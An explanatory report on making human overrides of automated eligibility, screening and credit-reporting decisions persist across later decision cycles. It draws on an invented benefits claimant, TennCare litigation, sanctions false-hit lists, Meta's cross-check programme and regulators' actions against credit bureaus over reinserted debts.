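# Making human overrides persist across repeated automated decisions about the same person

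## What it means for an override to persist

Public agencies, insurers, online platforms and credit bureaus use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that staff then approve. Many of these systems decide about the same person repeatedly. Maryland makes most food benefit recipients prove every six months that they still qualify, according to The Banner's *A Baltimore woman has had her food benefits cancelled repeatedly*. *Universal Credit and automated decision making* describes how the software behind Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, adjusts a working claimant's payment each month using earnings data from the tax authority.

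An *override* is a human decision, on review or appeal, that replaces an automated or automation-assisted decision about a person. If the system still holds the bad data, or if nobody recorded the reversal, the mistake may come back at the next decision and the person has to appeal again. An override *persists* if it governs later decisions about that person for as long as the facts and rules it was based on still hold.

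Guidance on human oversight tends to focus on an earlier moment. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on the point just before a system's output takes effect, when an operator can still step in. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), addresses whether the reviewer has the authority, training, independence, information and time to change an outcome. A reviewer who lacks these will produce few overrides worth preserving. But even if a reviewer has all of them and corrects a decision on appeal, the same wrong decision can return a year later.

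### One claimant, two reviews

Irene Kowal, an invented claimant, is 54 and has not worked since a spinal injury. She receives a disability benefit for people with little or no income, and the agency reviews her every year. Each review is one *decision cycle*, a round in which the system decides the same question about the same person, in this case whether Irene still qualifies.

A data feed brings in wage records from employers. Software matches the records to claimants by name, date of birth and national insurance number. A model uses the matched data to estimate the chance that the claimant no longer qualifies, as a score between 0 and 1. Any score above 0.70 produces a refusal, and the agency sends the claimant a notice that explains how to appeal.

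In the first year, an employer mistypes a digit, and a warehouse worker's wages appear in the feed under Irene's number. Her score is 0.82, and her benefit stops. She appeals. An appeal officer reads a letter from the employer admitting the mistake and overrides the decision by restoring her benefit.

Twelve months later, the employer is still filing wages under the wrong number. Irene's score is 0.82 again and the agency refuses her again, though her health, her real income and the rules have not changed. This is an *unjustified lapse*, which occurs when a later cycle repeats the reversed decision although nothing relevant has changed. If Irene had found a paid job in the meantime and the agency had refused her because of those real wages, it would have been a *justified lapse*. A justified lapse is any later departure from an override because the facts or rules have changed, or because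 someone has shown that the override was wrong.

Something close to this happened to Curtis Amos, a Tennessee man who has been paralysed since a car accident at 20 and needs 11 hours of professional nursing a day. His care depends on TennCare, the state's version of Medicaid, the American public health cover for people with low incomes or disabilities. On May 1, 2023, TennCare told him that his cover would end because he fitted no eligible group. Eight days later it reinstated him. In June it "made the same mistake again", the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a class action over lost cover. TennCare then sent another reinstatement notice. In August a TennCare worker wrongly ended his cover without notice, and his lawyers found out only by checking his online account. The court's findings do not show whether a person or the software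 made the correction in May, so it may not strictly count as an override.

It also took only a month, in a programme that renews eligibility yearly. Each month before the pandemic, TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals and about 200,000 further checks triggered by new information. Because new data can trigger a new decision at any time, an override could be overturned long before the next annual renewal.

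### Where the override can get lost

Irene's second refusal could have come about in at least six ways.

The agency may never have *stored* the override. The appeal officer sets her payment back to "active" and closes the file without recording anything about the wages. The agency then has no *override record*, which would state who the ruling concerned, which question it settled, on what evidence and for what reason, and how long it applies. This seems especially likely when agencies settle cases informally. Paula Cranfill, the Baltimore woman in The Banner's story, lost her food benefits at about half of her renewals over nearly a decade. When she asked for a hearing, the state restored them the same night, and several weeks later it asked her to withdraw the appeal. She did, and regretted it, because she had wanted a hearing "so they could mark that they did make a mistake". About half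 of the appeals filed with Maryland's hearings office over three fiscal years never reached a judge.

The software may also fail to *match* an existing record to the returning case. Irene may have married and changed her surname, or the agency may have given her a new case number. Some American states automatically re-check Social Security numbers at each renewal, and National Health Law Program's *A Promise Unfulfilled* warns that this can produce mismatches, and then denials, for people who have changed their name or gender marker. Matching can also wrongly combine different people's records. When TennCare moved to a new computer system in 2019, it merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family because both had the same case number in the old system. Letters went to the wrong address, nobody answered them, and Davis and her five children lost their coverage.

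In the story as told, the immediate problem is the *uncorrected source*, because the officer corrected the decision but not the wage record. Julie Spradlin, a Georgia woman with cerebral palsy who has not been able to work since 2012, received a letter from the Social Security Administration crediting her with $142,000 in earnings from a company in California. The state then denied her Medicaid assistance because of the reported income, and her subsidised housing was also at risk, according to WSB-TV's *Social Security errors for woman with disability put her in danger* (2026). If a state reviewer reversed the Medicaid denial but nobody removed the false earnings, the next check could pick them up again, and so could the housing authority.

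Even a stored and matched override may have no effect if there is no *departure rule*, which states what must be shown before a later decision may differ from an earlier ruling. Without one, the next assessor can open Irene's file, see the appeal and decide afresh. In *Status of Tribunal Award at next PIP review*, a British claimant posting as Lorrainep wrote that a tribunal had raised her disability benefit award, but the next assessor used the zero scores from before the tribunal as the baseline. One forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens. British case law does place a requirement on tribunals. Under the standard in *TS v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a tribunal that declines to renew an earlier award must briefly explain why, unless the reason is reasonably obvious from its findings.

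The override may also be *outweighed* by other inputs in a later decision. Suppose the agency adds Irene's successful appeal to the model's inputs, and this lowers her score from 0.82 to 0.76. That is still above the threshold of 0.70, so the agency refuses her anyway.

Last, a *model update* may erase it. If developers train a new version on past decisions, and the data include Irene's first refusal but not its reversal, they will be training it on the error as if it were correct. They may also drop the input that held her appeal. A change of computer system can do similar damage without any machine learning. Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn both qualified for TennCare in a category for people disabled since before the age of 22, which doesn't count certain Social Security income. The 2019 conversion put both in a different category, and TennCare then sent each a notice ending their cover because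 their income was too high. The conversion lost a category rather than an appeal ruling, but a stored override would have to survive the same kind of move.

These failures interact. If someone corrects the wage record at its source, Irene's score falls, and it hardly matters whether the agency kept her appeal file, because the override was needed only to correct a factual error. Suppose the officer had disagreed with the first assessor and judged from the medical evidence that Irene cannot walk 50 metres. There would then be no faulty record to correct, and her protection would depend on the agency storing the ruling, finding it again and giving it some authority over the next assessor.

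### Three corrections that are easy to confuse

When an agency says it has fixed Irene's case, it could mean that it carried out the override once, by restarting her payments and paying what it owed. It could mean that it will apply the override at her later reviews, which is persistence. Or it could mean that it has corrected the same error for other people, for instance by finding everyone whose number the employer mistyped.

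TennCare's record contains all three, in different combinations. Carlissa Caudill and Johnny Walker both received Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment that qualifies people for TennCare automatically. TennCare cut both of them off in 2019 because its new system failed to account for that properly. It restored their cover that autumn and backdated it, but backdating could not undo the two months in which Caudill, who has severe lung disease, had avoided treatment because she could not pay for it. TennCare confirmed both people's eligibility again in December 2022, so the correction seems to have lasted for them. Their cases and others also led TennCare to adopt a wider safeguard in 2020. It now asks the Social Security Administration for confirmation before relying on data showing that someone's federal payments have stopped.

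The families whom the conversion placed in the wrong households had no such safeguard. TennCare corrected Davis's case after she appealed, but the District Court found that TennCare could not tell who else it had misplaced and relied on those people to appeal or apply again.

So success of one kind is poor evidence of the others. A note on Irene's file might protect her for years while other people keep losing benefits because of numbers the same employer mistyped. A software repair might spare thousands of future claimants but leave the wrong wages in Irene's record. An agency that counts only how many appeals it has carried out can't tell from that count whether Irene or future claimants are protected.

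### How far and how long an override should reach

The agency could easily make Irene's override permanent by marking her "approved" and never reviewing her again, but that would prevent justified lapses as well as unjustified ones.

People's circumstances change. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, was too ill to work for eight years. The state wrongly denied her Medicaid in 2025 and took months to reverse the mistake, as Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in *'I just wanted to give up'*. She has since returned to work, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Because her new earnings may affect her eligibility, the state has a fair reason to review her income again, but not to repeat the original error. Rules also change. Pradhan and colleagues describe eligibility systems inundated with changes to comply with President Trump's tax and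 domestic policy law.

Other facts rarely change, and checking them again mostly creates chances for error. The National Health Law Program has seen states re-verify every enrollee's immigration status at each renewal, even when it had not changed, which caused immigrants to wrongly lose coverage. An override about such a fact can reasonably last longer than one about this year's wages.

Whether an override persists also depends on its *scope*, meaning which later decisions it covers. In April 2020 TennCare conceded its mistake about Michael Hill and restored him to the right category. In autumn 2021 it wrongly stopped paying his Medicare premiums, and in February 2023 it verified him again in the same category. The override held if it covered only his category, but lapsed in 2021 if it also covered the payments that came with that category. Because the number of lapses depends on the scope,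 somebody has to define the scope before counting them.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse, and it raises the possibility that racial bias drives some departures from the recommendations. The EDPS paper cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. Making every override permanent would preserve such mistakes. But the agency needs new evidence to show that an override was wrong, and Irene's second score of 0.82 is not new evidence, because it comes from the same wages that the appeal officer already examined and rejected.

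The Tennessee plaintiffs asked for roughly this kind of conditional protection. They wanted TennCare to restore people's coverage until it determined, through a reliable and lawful review, that they were no longer eligible.

### Repeated decisions and their causes

Much of the evidence about lost overrides comes from processes that mix software and staff, so a repeated decision does not by itself show that a model caused it. Cranfill blames her cancellations on an office that opens its mail too late. The Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida's Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* describes Penelope, a five-year-old whose mother fought to have her Medicaid reinstated. Penelope lost it again months later without notice. This looks like an unjustified lapse, but software, a caseworker or a missing form could each have caused it.

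A decision labeled "automated" may still involve staff. The consulting firm Deloitte, which builds eligibility systems for many states, advertised "no-touch" approvals in its bid for an Arkansas contract, while former caseworkers describe frequent errors and manual workarounds, according to an investigation that ArcaMax republished. Software can also influence decisions that staff formally make, which the EDPS paper calls "quasi-automation". If a caseworker signs a second refusal because the system recommends it, both the caseworker and the system contribute to any error. In a KFF Health News story carried by Medical Xpress (2024), attorneys, consumer advocates and union workers said it can be hard to know who is at fault when these systems fail.

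TennCare's system applies eligibility rules that programmers have turned into an algorithm, unlike the scoring model in Irene's case. It can decide without human involvement, though workers also enter data, search for missing information and end people's cover themselves. According to NCLEJ's *Federal court*, the programme's director attributed eligibility errors to inaccurate data, worker error or "some other systems defect". Sometimes more than one cause affects the same household, as in the Turner family, where a software defect led to wrongful denials for two of the children and a worker's mistake caused the problem with the newborn's case.

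## What to store when a human overrides a decision

If the agency restores Irene's payment without storing the reason, neither the software nor the next officer will have a record that somebody already examined and rejected the warehouse wages.

Data protection guidance covers part of what to store. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to record every decision an AI system makes, whether the person contested it, and whether it changed as a result. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO also asks them to record how the human reviewed the decision. An auditor could use these records to count Irene's successful appeal. To prevent the second refusal, the agency also needs to know why the officer disagreed with the system and which later decisions that disagreement covers.

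### A completed record

Irene's override record might look like this.

| Field | Irene's record |
|---|---|
| Person | Irene Kowal, claimant 48213; national insurance number, date of birth, any former surnames and case numbers |
| Question decided | Do the wages filed under Irene's number count as her income? |
| Original output | Score of 0.82 against a threshold of 0.70; benefit refused on 3 March 2025 |
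| Reviewer's authority | Appeal officer, staff number 117, with power to replace a refusal |
| Evidence seen | Wage entries from the data feed; employer's letter of 14 April 2025 admitting that it mistyped a digit |
| Reason | The wages belong to someone else, who works in the employer's warehouse |
| Rule and model version | Income rules in force in March 2025; scoring model 4.1 |
| Scope | This warehouse worker's wages, past or future, whenever the employer files them under Irene's number. Does not cover other wages or her health |
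| Review date | February 2026, before the next annual review; sooner if the employer corrects its filing or Irene reports a job |

The officer restored Irene's benefit but examined only the wages, so the question the officer decided was narrower than whether she qualifies. If the record said only that she qualifies, a later officer might treat her health as settled too. Or the later officer might find that her health had improved and throw out the whole ruling, including the finding on the wages.

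The record needs several identifiers because two people can share a name and birth date. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, West Midlands Police merged the records of two people with the same name and date of birth who lived in the same area. This led to errors on at least four occasions, and officers responding to serious safeguarding concerns went to the wrong person's address. An override matched only on name and birth date could protect a stranger and leave Irene unprotected.

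Irene's agency has a practical reason to keep the refusal on record, marked as a mistake, even if she would prefer it deleted. Unless it keeps the 0.82 and the data behind it, nobody can see that next year's refusal repeats this one. The ICO accepts that organisations may keep records of mistakes as long as they clearly label them as such. In one of its examples, a tribunal finds that an employer unfairly dismissed someone for alleged misconduct, and the employee wants every reference to misconduct removed. The employer may keep the record of the dismissal, which did happen, but the record should reflect the tribunal's ruling.

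The ICO's draft says a reviewer should have all the relevant data the system used, along with anything the person adds. A record of which evidence the officer saw also helps the next officer tell new evidence from old. When the warehouse wages come back, the next officer can see that they are old evidence.

### How the reason sets the scope

The reason "the income figure belongs to someone else" should last, because it stays true for as long as the employer files the warehouse worker's wages under Irene's number.

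The override's scope still needs careful wording. Based on the officer's reason, it should cover one other person's wages from one employer. The wages that arrive in the second year are new entries for new months, which the officer never saw. If the override covers only the entries in the first appeal, Irene will lose her benefit again, even though the agency stored the ruling and found it. But an override that covers every wage under her number would also hide wages from a job she really has.

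Now suppose the agency had stopped Irene's benefit because she missed a medical assessment in November, and the officer restored it because she was too ill to travel that month. The officer's decision shouldn't excuse her from an assessment in the spring, but it permanently excuses the one she missed in November. If the system later counts missed appointments over twelve months and penalises anyone with three, it must not count that one.

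A finding that Irene cannot walk 50 metres may hold for years or change after an operation. The ICO advises organisations to record any relevant changes to the underlying facts and, where appropriate, whose opinion an entry is. An officer could follow that advice by naming the doctor whose evidence settled the point and scheduling a review for when the doctor expects a change.

A drop-down menu of reasons would leave out most of this. "New evidence" could describe both the employer's letter and a hospital note about November, even though the two rulings need very different scopes. The EDPS paper suggests that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. A written explanation helps the next officer, but the scope must also be stored in fields that software can check, such as the employer's reference, the claimant's number and the dates.

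### Notes, flags, rules and corrections

The easiest way to store Irene's override is a note on her file. If a caseworker reads it before deciding, it can spare her another appeal, and if the agency refuses her anyway, she can cite it. But her second refusal happens automatically when a score crosses a threshold, and no one opens her file. Software that reads only structured fields will miss the note, and a system built on a language model may lose it.

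A flag stops the software from refusing Irene on its own and sends her case to a person. Each review takes staff time, and the flag protects her only if her payments continue while the case waits. Even then, an officer who sees the flag and a score of 0.82, with no account of the appeal, may well sign the refusal.

With a binding rule, the software must leave the warehouse wages out when it scores Irene, so nobody has to remember the appeal. But the rule also enforces mistaken rulings, and it keeps enforcing a ruling after the facts change. Rulings that depend on judgment are also harder to turn into rules, because software can't easily check whether Irene's walking has improved.

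Correcting the underlying data removes the wages from Irene's record, and so from every later decision that draws on it, including decisions by other agencies. It doesn't help her if the facts were accurate and the officer and the first assessor disagreed about how to judge them. Correction also isn't always possible. After West Midlands Police merged its two records, nobody could separate them because of how the system was designed.

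A correction also may not last, because Irene's employer is still using the wrong number. The next batch of data can put the wages back, much as deleted entries can return to a credit file. Advertisers have the same problem with people who opt out of marketing. In *Database practice suppression*, the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, warns that simply deleting someone's details could lead to future breaches if the same details come in again. It tells advertisers to keep a list of people who have opted out and to check new marketing lists against it.

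Irene's agency would do best to correct the wage record and keep a rule that excludes the same wages if they reappear. It could reserve the flag for cases near the edge of the override's scope, such as wages from a second employer, and attach the note so that whoever picks up the case knows what the officer found. If the dispute had been about how well she could walk, a flag with the full reason attached would probably be better.

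### How screening software reuses cleared matches

Banks face a similar problem when they screen customers against government sanctions lists. Some customers trigger an alert only because their name resembles a listed name. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen large banks, notes that banks may rescreen as often as daily, so an analyst could have to clear the same innocent customer every day. To avoid this, banks keep "Good Guys" lists of common false matches. Unlike Irene, who appealed, the customer may never know about the alert, but the bank still has to apply the analyst's decision in the next screening.

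In 2006 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described border and air-travel agencies' procedures for speeding frequently misidentified travellers through screening once staff had confirmed that they were not on the terrorist watch list. A later GAO report warns that officials may still mistake people for someone on the list.

WorkFusion sells software that searches for news articles suggesting that a bank's customer may pose a risk, uses machine learning to judge whether each article is relevant, and creates a task for a human to review the findings. WorkFusion's *Explore decision reapplication* explains what happens when an article turns up again. In the manual's example, an analyst reviews all five articles found in an investigation of customer 123. A second investigation of the same customer also finds five articles, three of which match earlier ones. The software reapplies the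 analyst's decisions to those three and leaves the other two for a person to review.

Each ruling therefore covers one customer and one article, so dismissing one fraud story does not clear the customer of later ones. A ruling can also be reused only if both investigations use the same customer ID.

The bank can also set how many matching decisions analysts must reach before the software reuses one, and how many different analysts must have reached them. If it sets both to two, a second analyst must review the article the next time it appears and reach the same decision before the software reuses it.

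This caution makes sense for a bank, where one careless clearance could hide a risky customer for years. In a benefits agency, Irene would have to lose her money twice and win two appeals before her first ruling counted. The agency can instead restore her payments at once on one officer's ruling, and have another officer check that ruling before it becomes a binding rule. The EDPS paper describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first decision, or can assess the case without knowing that decision, to reduce its influence.

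WorkFusion's documented safeguards look weaker when a customer's details change. Suppose an analyst dismissed an article about a fraudster born in 1961 because the bank's file gave the customer's birth year as 1975. If the bank then discovers that 1975 was a typing error for 1961, the reason for the dismissal no longer holds. According to the manual, the software generates a comment explaining that the birth year differs, but the manual doesn't mention a new review. A bank can also set the software to skip the human task when analysts have already reviewed every article, in which case perhaps nobody will read the comment in time.

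### Entries that outlive their reason

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, addresses lists of people and firms that triggered a match but that staff cleared after a thorough review in its *False Hit Lists Guidance*. Screening software typically suppresses later alerts about anyone on such a list. OFAC calls the lists a common and legitimate practice, but suggests reviewing an entry after any meaningful change in a direct customer's information, such as a new address, owner or date of birth.

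OFAC issued the guidance on 21 October 2015, the same day as an enforcement notice about an outdated list. M&I Bank had a customer, a carpet dealer, with "Persian" in its name. The name kept triggering alerts, so in May 2009 the bank put the company on its false hit list. At the time, a general licence allowed Americans to import Iranian carpets. OFAC revoked the licence in September 2010, but the bank left the company on the list.

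In February and March 2011 the bank broke sanctions rules by making six transfers for the company, totalling $67,357, to pay off a debt for Iranian carpets. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for October 21, 2015* (2015) reports that another bank stopped the first transfer and asked about it. An M&I employee found out what the money was for but did not tell the compliance department, and five more transfers followed.

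An annual review would not have caught this, because reviews counted from the original entry would have fallen in May 2010, before the licence ended, and May 2011, after the last transfer. OFAC faulted M&I for having no procedure to update its own list when the sanctions rules, rather than the list of sanctioned names, changed. This is why Irene's record includes the rule and model version. When the income rules change, the agency can search for every override that relied on the old rules.

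OFAC also advises banks not to let an old clearance automatically suppress alerts caused by a new or amended sanctions entry that resembles the cleared name. Similarly, wages reported for Irene from another employer would need a new review, even if they resemble the ones the officer rejected. The M&I employee's silence suggests that anyone who learns something that undermines an entry needs a quick way to get it reviewed.

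The review date in Irene's record should prompt a check without automatically ending the override. If the override expired because nobody did the review, she would lose the benefit again because of the warehouse wages.

### Lists that shield favoured people

A store of overrides could also become a list of people who are mostly exempt from the rules. Meta's cross-check programme added a layer of review before the company enforced its rules against certain accounts. According to BusinessLIVE's *Meta Oversight Board demands overhaul of VIP exemption* (2022), the programme covered millions of accounts belonging to celebrities, politicians and other influential users, and gave them extra leeway to post content that broke the rules.

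Meta had presented its cross-check programme as a way to avoid mistakes. The Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, examined the programme at Meta's request after disclosures in the Wall Street Journal. The board found that cross-check favoured users of commercial value to Meta and called for "radically" more transparency. Meta agreed to many of the board's suggestions but declined those that would have revealed more about who was in the programme, as Engadget reported in *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program but won't disclose who*.

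Overrides, like cross-check, are meant to avoid mistakes, so a good purpose is not much of a safeguard. How someone gets onto the list matters more. Cross-check protected influential users because of who they were, and it applied to whatever they posted next. Irene has an override because an officer examined particular wages, and it gives her no advantage on any other question. An agency can maintain that difference by rejecting any entry that lacks a ruling, evidence or a limited scope.

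It also matters who can change and check the stored overrides. The Wolfsberg Group tells banks to document their reasons for suppressing alerts, let only appropriate people add or remove list entries, and have independent staff or outside firms test the screening rules. A public agency could also publish how many overrides it holds and for which groups of claimants, so outsiders can check whether well-connected people get more of them.

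### How long to keep the record

The agency can't keep everything about Irene's appeal forever. ICO's *Right to erasure* lists the grounds on which people in Britain can have their personal data erased, including that the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose. But if the agency deletes the override while the employer is still filing the wrong wages, nothing will stop the next refusal.

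When someone objects to direct marketing, the ICO's *Right to object* usually recommends suppression over complete erasure, which means keeping "just enough information" to respect the person's wishes in future. The agency could apply the same approach to Irene's override by keeping her identifiers, the employer's reference, and the ruling with its reason and scope. It doesn't need the warehouse worker's name for this, and it could eventually replace the employer's letter with a line stating the letter's date and what the employer admitted.

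An override needs a fuller record than a marketing opt-out because a later officer may have grounds to question the ruling, whereas nobody has to justify refusing advertisements. If the ruling was about Irene's ability to walk, the agency may have to keep the medical evidence for as long as the ruling stands, with tight limits on who can open it. Once she has permanently stopped receiving the benefit and the time for any claim or appeal about it has passed, the override no longer applies to any decisions, and the agency can delete what remains of the record.

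## Matching returning data to an earlier correction: credit reports

Irene's override record helps her only if the software can match next year's wages to the ones the officer rejected. American credit bureaus have the same problem on a much larger scale. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion compile files on most adults in the United States and sell reports based on them to lenders, landlords and employers. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) against the company from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator.

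Lenders and debt collectors supply the information in credit files and regularly send new data. If a credit bureau deletes a wrong debt but the lender's own records still contain it, the lender's next update can put it back. *Reinsertion* means that information deleted after a dispute has returned to the credit file.

### How a deleted debt comes back

Dana Whitlock, an invented borrower, separated from her husband in March 2023. He stopped paying his Fairmont Bank credit card that month, and she fell behind on her own Fairmont card. The bank had wrongly recorded her as a joint holder of his card, so both debts appeared in her credit file. She disputed his debt, the bank admitted its mistake, and the credit bureau deleted the entry.

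Like Irene's employer, Fairmont might then send the same entry again, because it told the credit bureau about the mistake but never corrected its own accounts system. The credit bureau has a fair chance of catching the repeated entry, since the bank's name and account number have not changed.

The error is harder to catch when a debt is sold. Suppose Fairmont sells both debts to a collector, Northgate Recovery, and the account data still names Dana as a joint holder of her husband's card. Northgate, which may not know about the dispute, reports the debt under its own name, with its own account number and a balance that now includes interest.

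### Two versions of one debt

After the sale, the credit bureau receives two entries from Northgate. One is for the husband's debt, which should stay out of Dana's file, and the other is for her own card debt, which belongs there.

| Field | Deleted entry | Same debt after the sale | Dana's own card after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Fairmont Bank | Northgate Recovery | Northgate Recovery |
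| Account number | 4417 0926 | NR-550318 | NR-550319 |
| Original creditor | Fairmont Bank | Fairmont Bank | Fairmont Bank |
| First missed payment | March 2023 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Current balance | $1,840 | $2,016 | $1,905 |
| Highest past balance | $2,150 | $2,150 | $3,400 |

The simplest rule blocks a new entry only if it has the same supplier and account number as a deleted one. This blocks the debt if Fairmont resends it, but Northgate's version differs in both fields, so it still enters Dana's file.

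A looser rule could ignore those two fields and compare the original creditor and the month of the first missed payment, which stay the same when a debt is sold. Credit bureaus should have the date because a federal provision, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires anyone who reports that a delinquent account has gone to collection to supply the date of delinquency within 90 days. The looser rule matches both the husband's debt and Dana's own card, though.

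Adding the current balance to the comparison could make matching less accurate. Northgate's figure for the husband's debt is 9.6% above the deleted balance, while Dana's own debt is 3.5% above it. A rule that allows a difference of up to 5% would block Dana's own debt and let the husband's through. A rule that allows 10% would block both. The highest past balance does distinguish the two debts, but only if Northgate passes it on. If Northgate instead enters $1,840, the amount outstanding when it bought the debt, a strict comparison will miss the match.

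Any such rule can fail in two ways. A missed match lets a deleted debt return, and Dana may then lose a loan or a tenancy and have to start another dispute. A false match treats a different debt as the deleted one, so lenders don't see money she owes. A stricter rule produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, though better data can reduce both.

The credit bureau could automatically block only exact matches, hold partial ones, and ask Northgate for the account number that Fairmont used. In Dana's case, Northgate's answer would settle the question. The check would take some staff time, and her genuine debt would appear later.

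The credit bureau should loosen only how it compares accounts. If it also matched people more loosely, it could apply Dana's correction to a stranger or put a stranger's debts in her file.

### What the law requires before a deleted debt returns

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 originally required credit bureaus to delete disputed information that they found inaccurate or could no longer verify, but did not require them to keep it out afterwards. Congress rewrote the provision in 1996, and the current version, titled *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code, directly addresses the reinsertion of deleted information.

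A credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. If it finds the information inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it, it must correct or delete the entry and tell the supplier. The bureau may restore deleted information only if the supplier certifies that the information is complete and accurate.

If the credit bureau puts the information back, it must tell the consumer in writing within five business days, or by another means the consumer has authorised. It must also give the name and address of the supplier involved and explain that the consumer can add a statement disputing the entry. Separately, it must maintain "reasonable procedures designed to prevent the reappearance" of deleted information that no supplier has certified.

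So under the law, a match is a reason to ask the supplier to certify the entry, not a permanent bar. This makes a false match less harmful. If the credit bureau mistakes Dana's own card for the deleted debt, Northgate can certify the card and the entry goes in. This is an argument for matching fairly loosely, provided the bureau asks for certification promptly instead of discarding the entry.

Certification is a weak departure rule because the provision does not require the supplier to provide new evidence or address the reason for the deletion. Northgate could look at the data it bought, see Dana's name on the account, and certify her husband's debt in good faith. The credit bureau had to tell Fairmont about the deletion, but the provision does not require it to tell a later buyer. Dana would then depend on the notice, which would let her dispute the debt again before a lender sees it if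 she acts quickly.

Some deletions deserve less protection than Dana's. If Fairmont had been unable to verify the debt, the credit bureau would have had to delete the entry without anyone deciding whether she owed the money. A collector who later produced a signed agreement would have a good reason to restore the entry, and letting the deletion lapse would be justified. The statute's certification rule is the same in both cases, so the bureau could distinguish them only by storing the reason for each deletion.

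None of these protections works if the credit bureau fails to recognise the returning debt. It will neither ask Northgate for a certification nor send Dana a notice, because its system treats the debt as new. Yet the statute doesn't specify how similar two entries must be to count as the same debt, or which fields to compare.

### The 2015 settlement with the states

In 2015 Equifax, Experian and TransUnion settled an investigation by 31 states. The states were concerned, among other things, that the companies lacked reasonable procedures to stop deleted information from reappearing. The companies denied any wrongdoing in the settlement, the State Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance/Assurance of Voluntary Discontinuance*.

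Much of what the settlement requires on reinsertion repeats the federal statute. Its rules for debt collectors probably matter more for matching. The credit bureaus agreed to reject data from collectors who leave out the original creditor's name, one of the few fields that connect Northgate's entry to Fairmont's. They also agreed to instruct collectors who sell accounts on how to report and delete them, and to periodically remove or suppress unpaid collection accounts that a collector had not updated for six months.

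The settlement also requires the credit bureaus to share information about some errors. When a bureau confirms that it has mixed up two people's files, it must tell the other two, which must investigate whether they have the same problem. The bureaus also share disputes over entries that mark someone as dead. A bureau that receives such a dispute must investigate, and if it finds the marker inaccurate, it must act to stop it from reappearing.

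The federal statute also provides an automated system through which a supplier that finds its own information wrong can notify the other nationwide credit bureaus. Fairmont could use it to correct Dana's file at all three, but this would not help much if Northgate later sent the debt to all three.

### What the CFPB found at Equifax

In an order dated 17 January 2025, the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty on Equifax. The CFPB found failings in the company's dispute systems since at least October 2017, about two years after the settlement with the states. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and no court has tested them.

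When Equifax deleted an entry after a dispute, it usually "suppressed" the entry, removing it from reports but keeping a record in its system to stop it from returning. In some circumstances, Equifax instead made a "hard delete", which left no record that the entry had existed, so Equifax had nothing to compare with the next file it received.

Even where a trace remained, Equifax generally blocked a returning entry only if certain fields matched exactly or differed trivially. The CFPB concluded that the same information from a different supplier could get past this check, which significantly affects people whose debts pass to a new collector or buyer. Equifax also sometimes let suppliers send batch files that overwrote information it might already have corrected.

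Better matching would not have fixed every case. In some, Equifax recognised that a deleted entry had returned but neither required the supplier to certify it nor told the consumer in time.

A consumer who noticed the error and complained had further trouble, because Equifax had no code for a dispute about information it had already deleted. Even when the consumer explained that an old error had come back, Equifax typically did not check whether an earlier dispute had removed the entry, and it coded the complaint as if that dispute had never happened. It also did not tell the supplier that the consumer had already won the earlier dispute.

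If someone disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax also presumed the later disputes to be frivolous or irrelevant unless they contained new information. Dana would have no new information, since her proof is the bank's original admission. Equifax had inadequate procedures for distinguishing people whose successful correction had been reversed from people who kept resending a failed complaint, for whom the policy may be reasonable. The CFPB found that Equifax had recognised this problem internally but had not devoted the resources to fix it.

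Part of the difficulty was that Equifax stored information about earlier disputes in several systems, so staff had to gather it and reconstruct the results. The order requires Equifax to keep each dispute accessible in a single record for three years, showing what the consumer and the supplier sent, what changed in the file and how Equifax resolved the dispute. The system must flag repeat disputes and show whether an earlier one led to a deletion or correction. Before dismissing a new dispute as frivolous, Equifax must review any other disputes about the same item from the previous 90 days.

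Three years may be too short for some debts. The statutory ban on reinserting entries without certification has no end date, so the trace of a deleted entry may have to be kept longer than the dispute record. If a collector reported the husband's debt again in the fourth year, Equifax might recognise the debt but no longer have a record of why it had deleted the entry.

The order requires Equifax to have rules that identify "likely identical accounts", whether the information comes from the original supplier or another one. This standard is looser than the one the CFPB criticised. Equifax must submit the rules to the CFPB, which can demand changes. At least once a year, Equifax must also analyse how well its procedures against reinsertion work. Equifax initially chooses which fields to compare, and the order sets no limit on missed or false matches. An annual analysis that counted only the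 debts Equifax blocked would show neither kind of mistake. To find both, Equifax would also have to sample entries it let through and ask suppliers about some it blocked.

The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) describes a much reduced supervision programme and says the agency terminated or modified over twenty final orders. The agency's summary of the case, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, mentions no change to the Equifax order.

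### What the CFPB alleges about Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025. Its *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) alleges that Experian's procedures stop only the same supplier from reporting a deleted debt again. It alleges that a company that buys the debt can put it back on the report without Experian requiring certification or notifying the consumer. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

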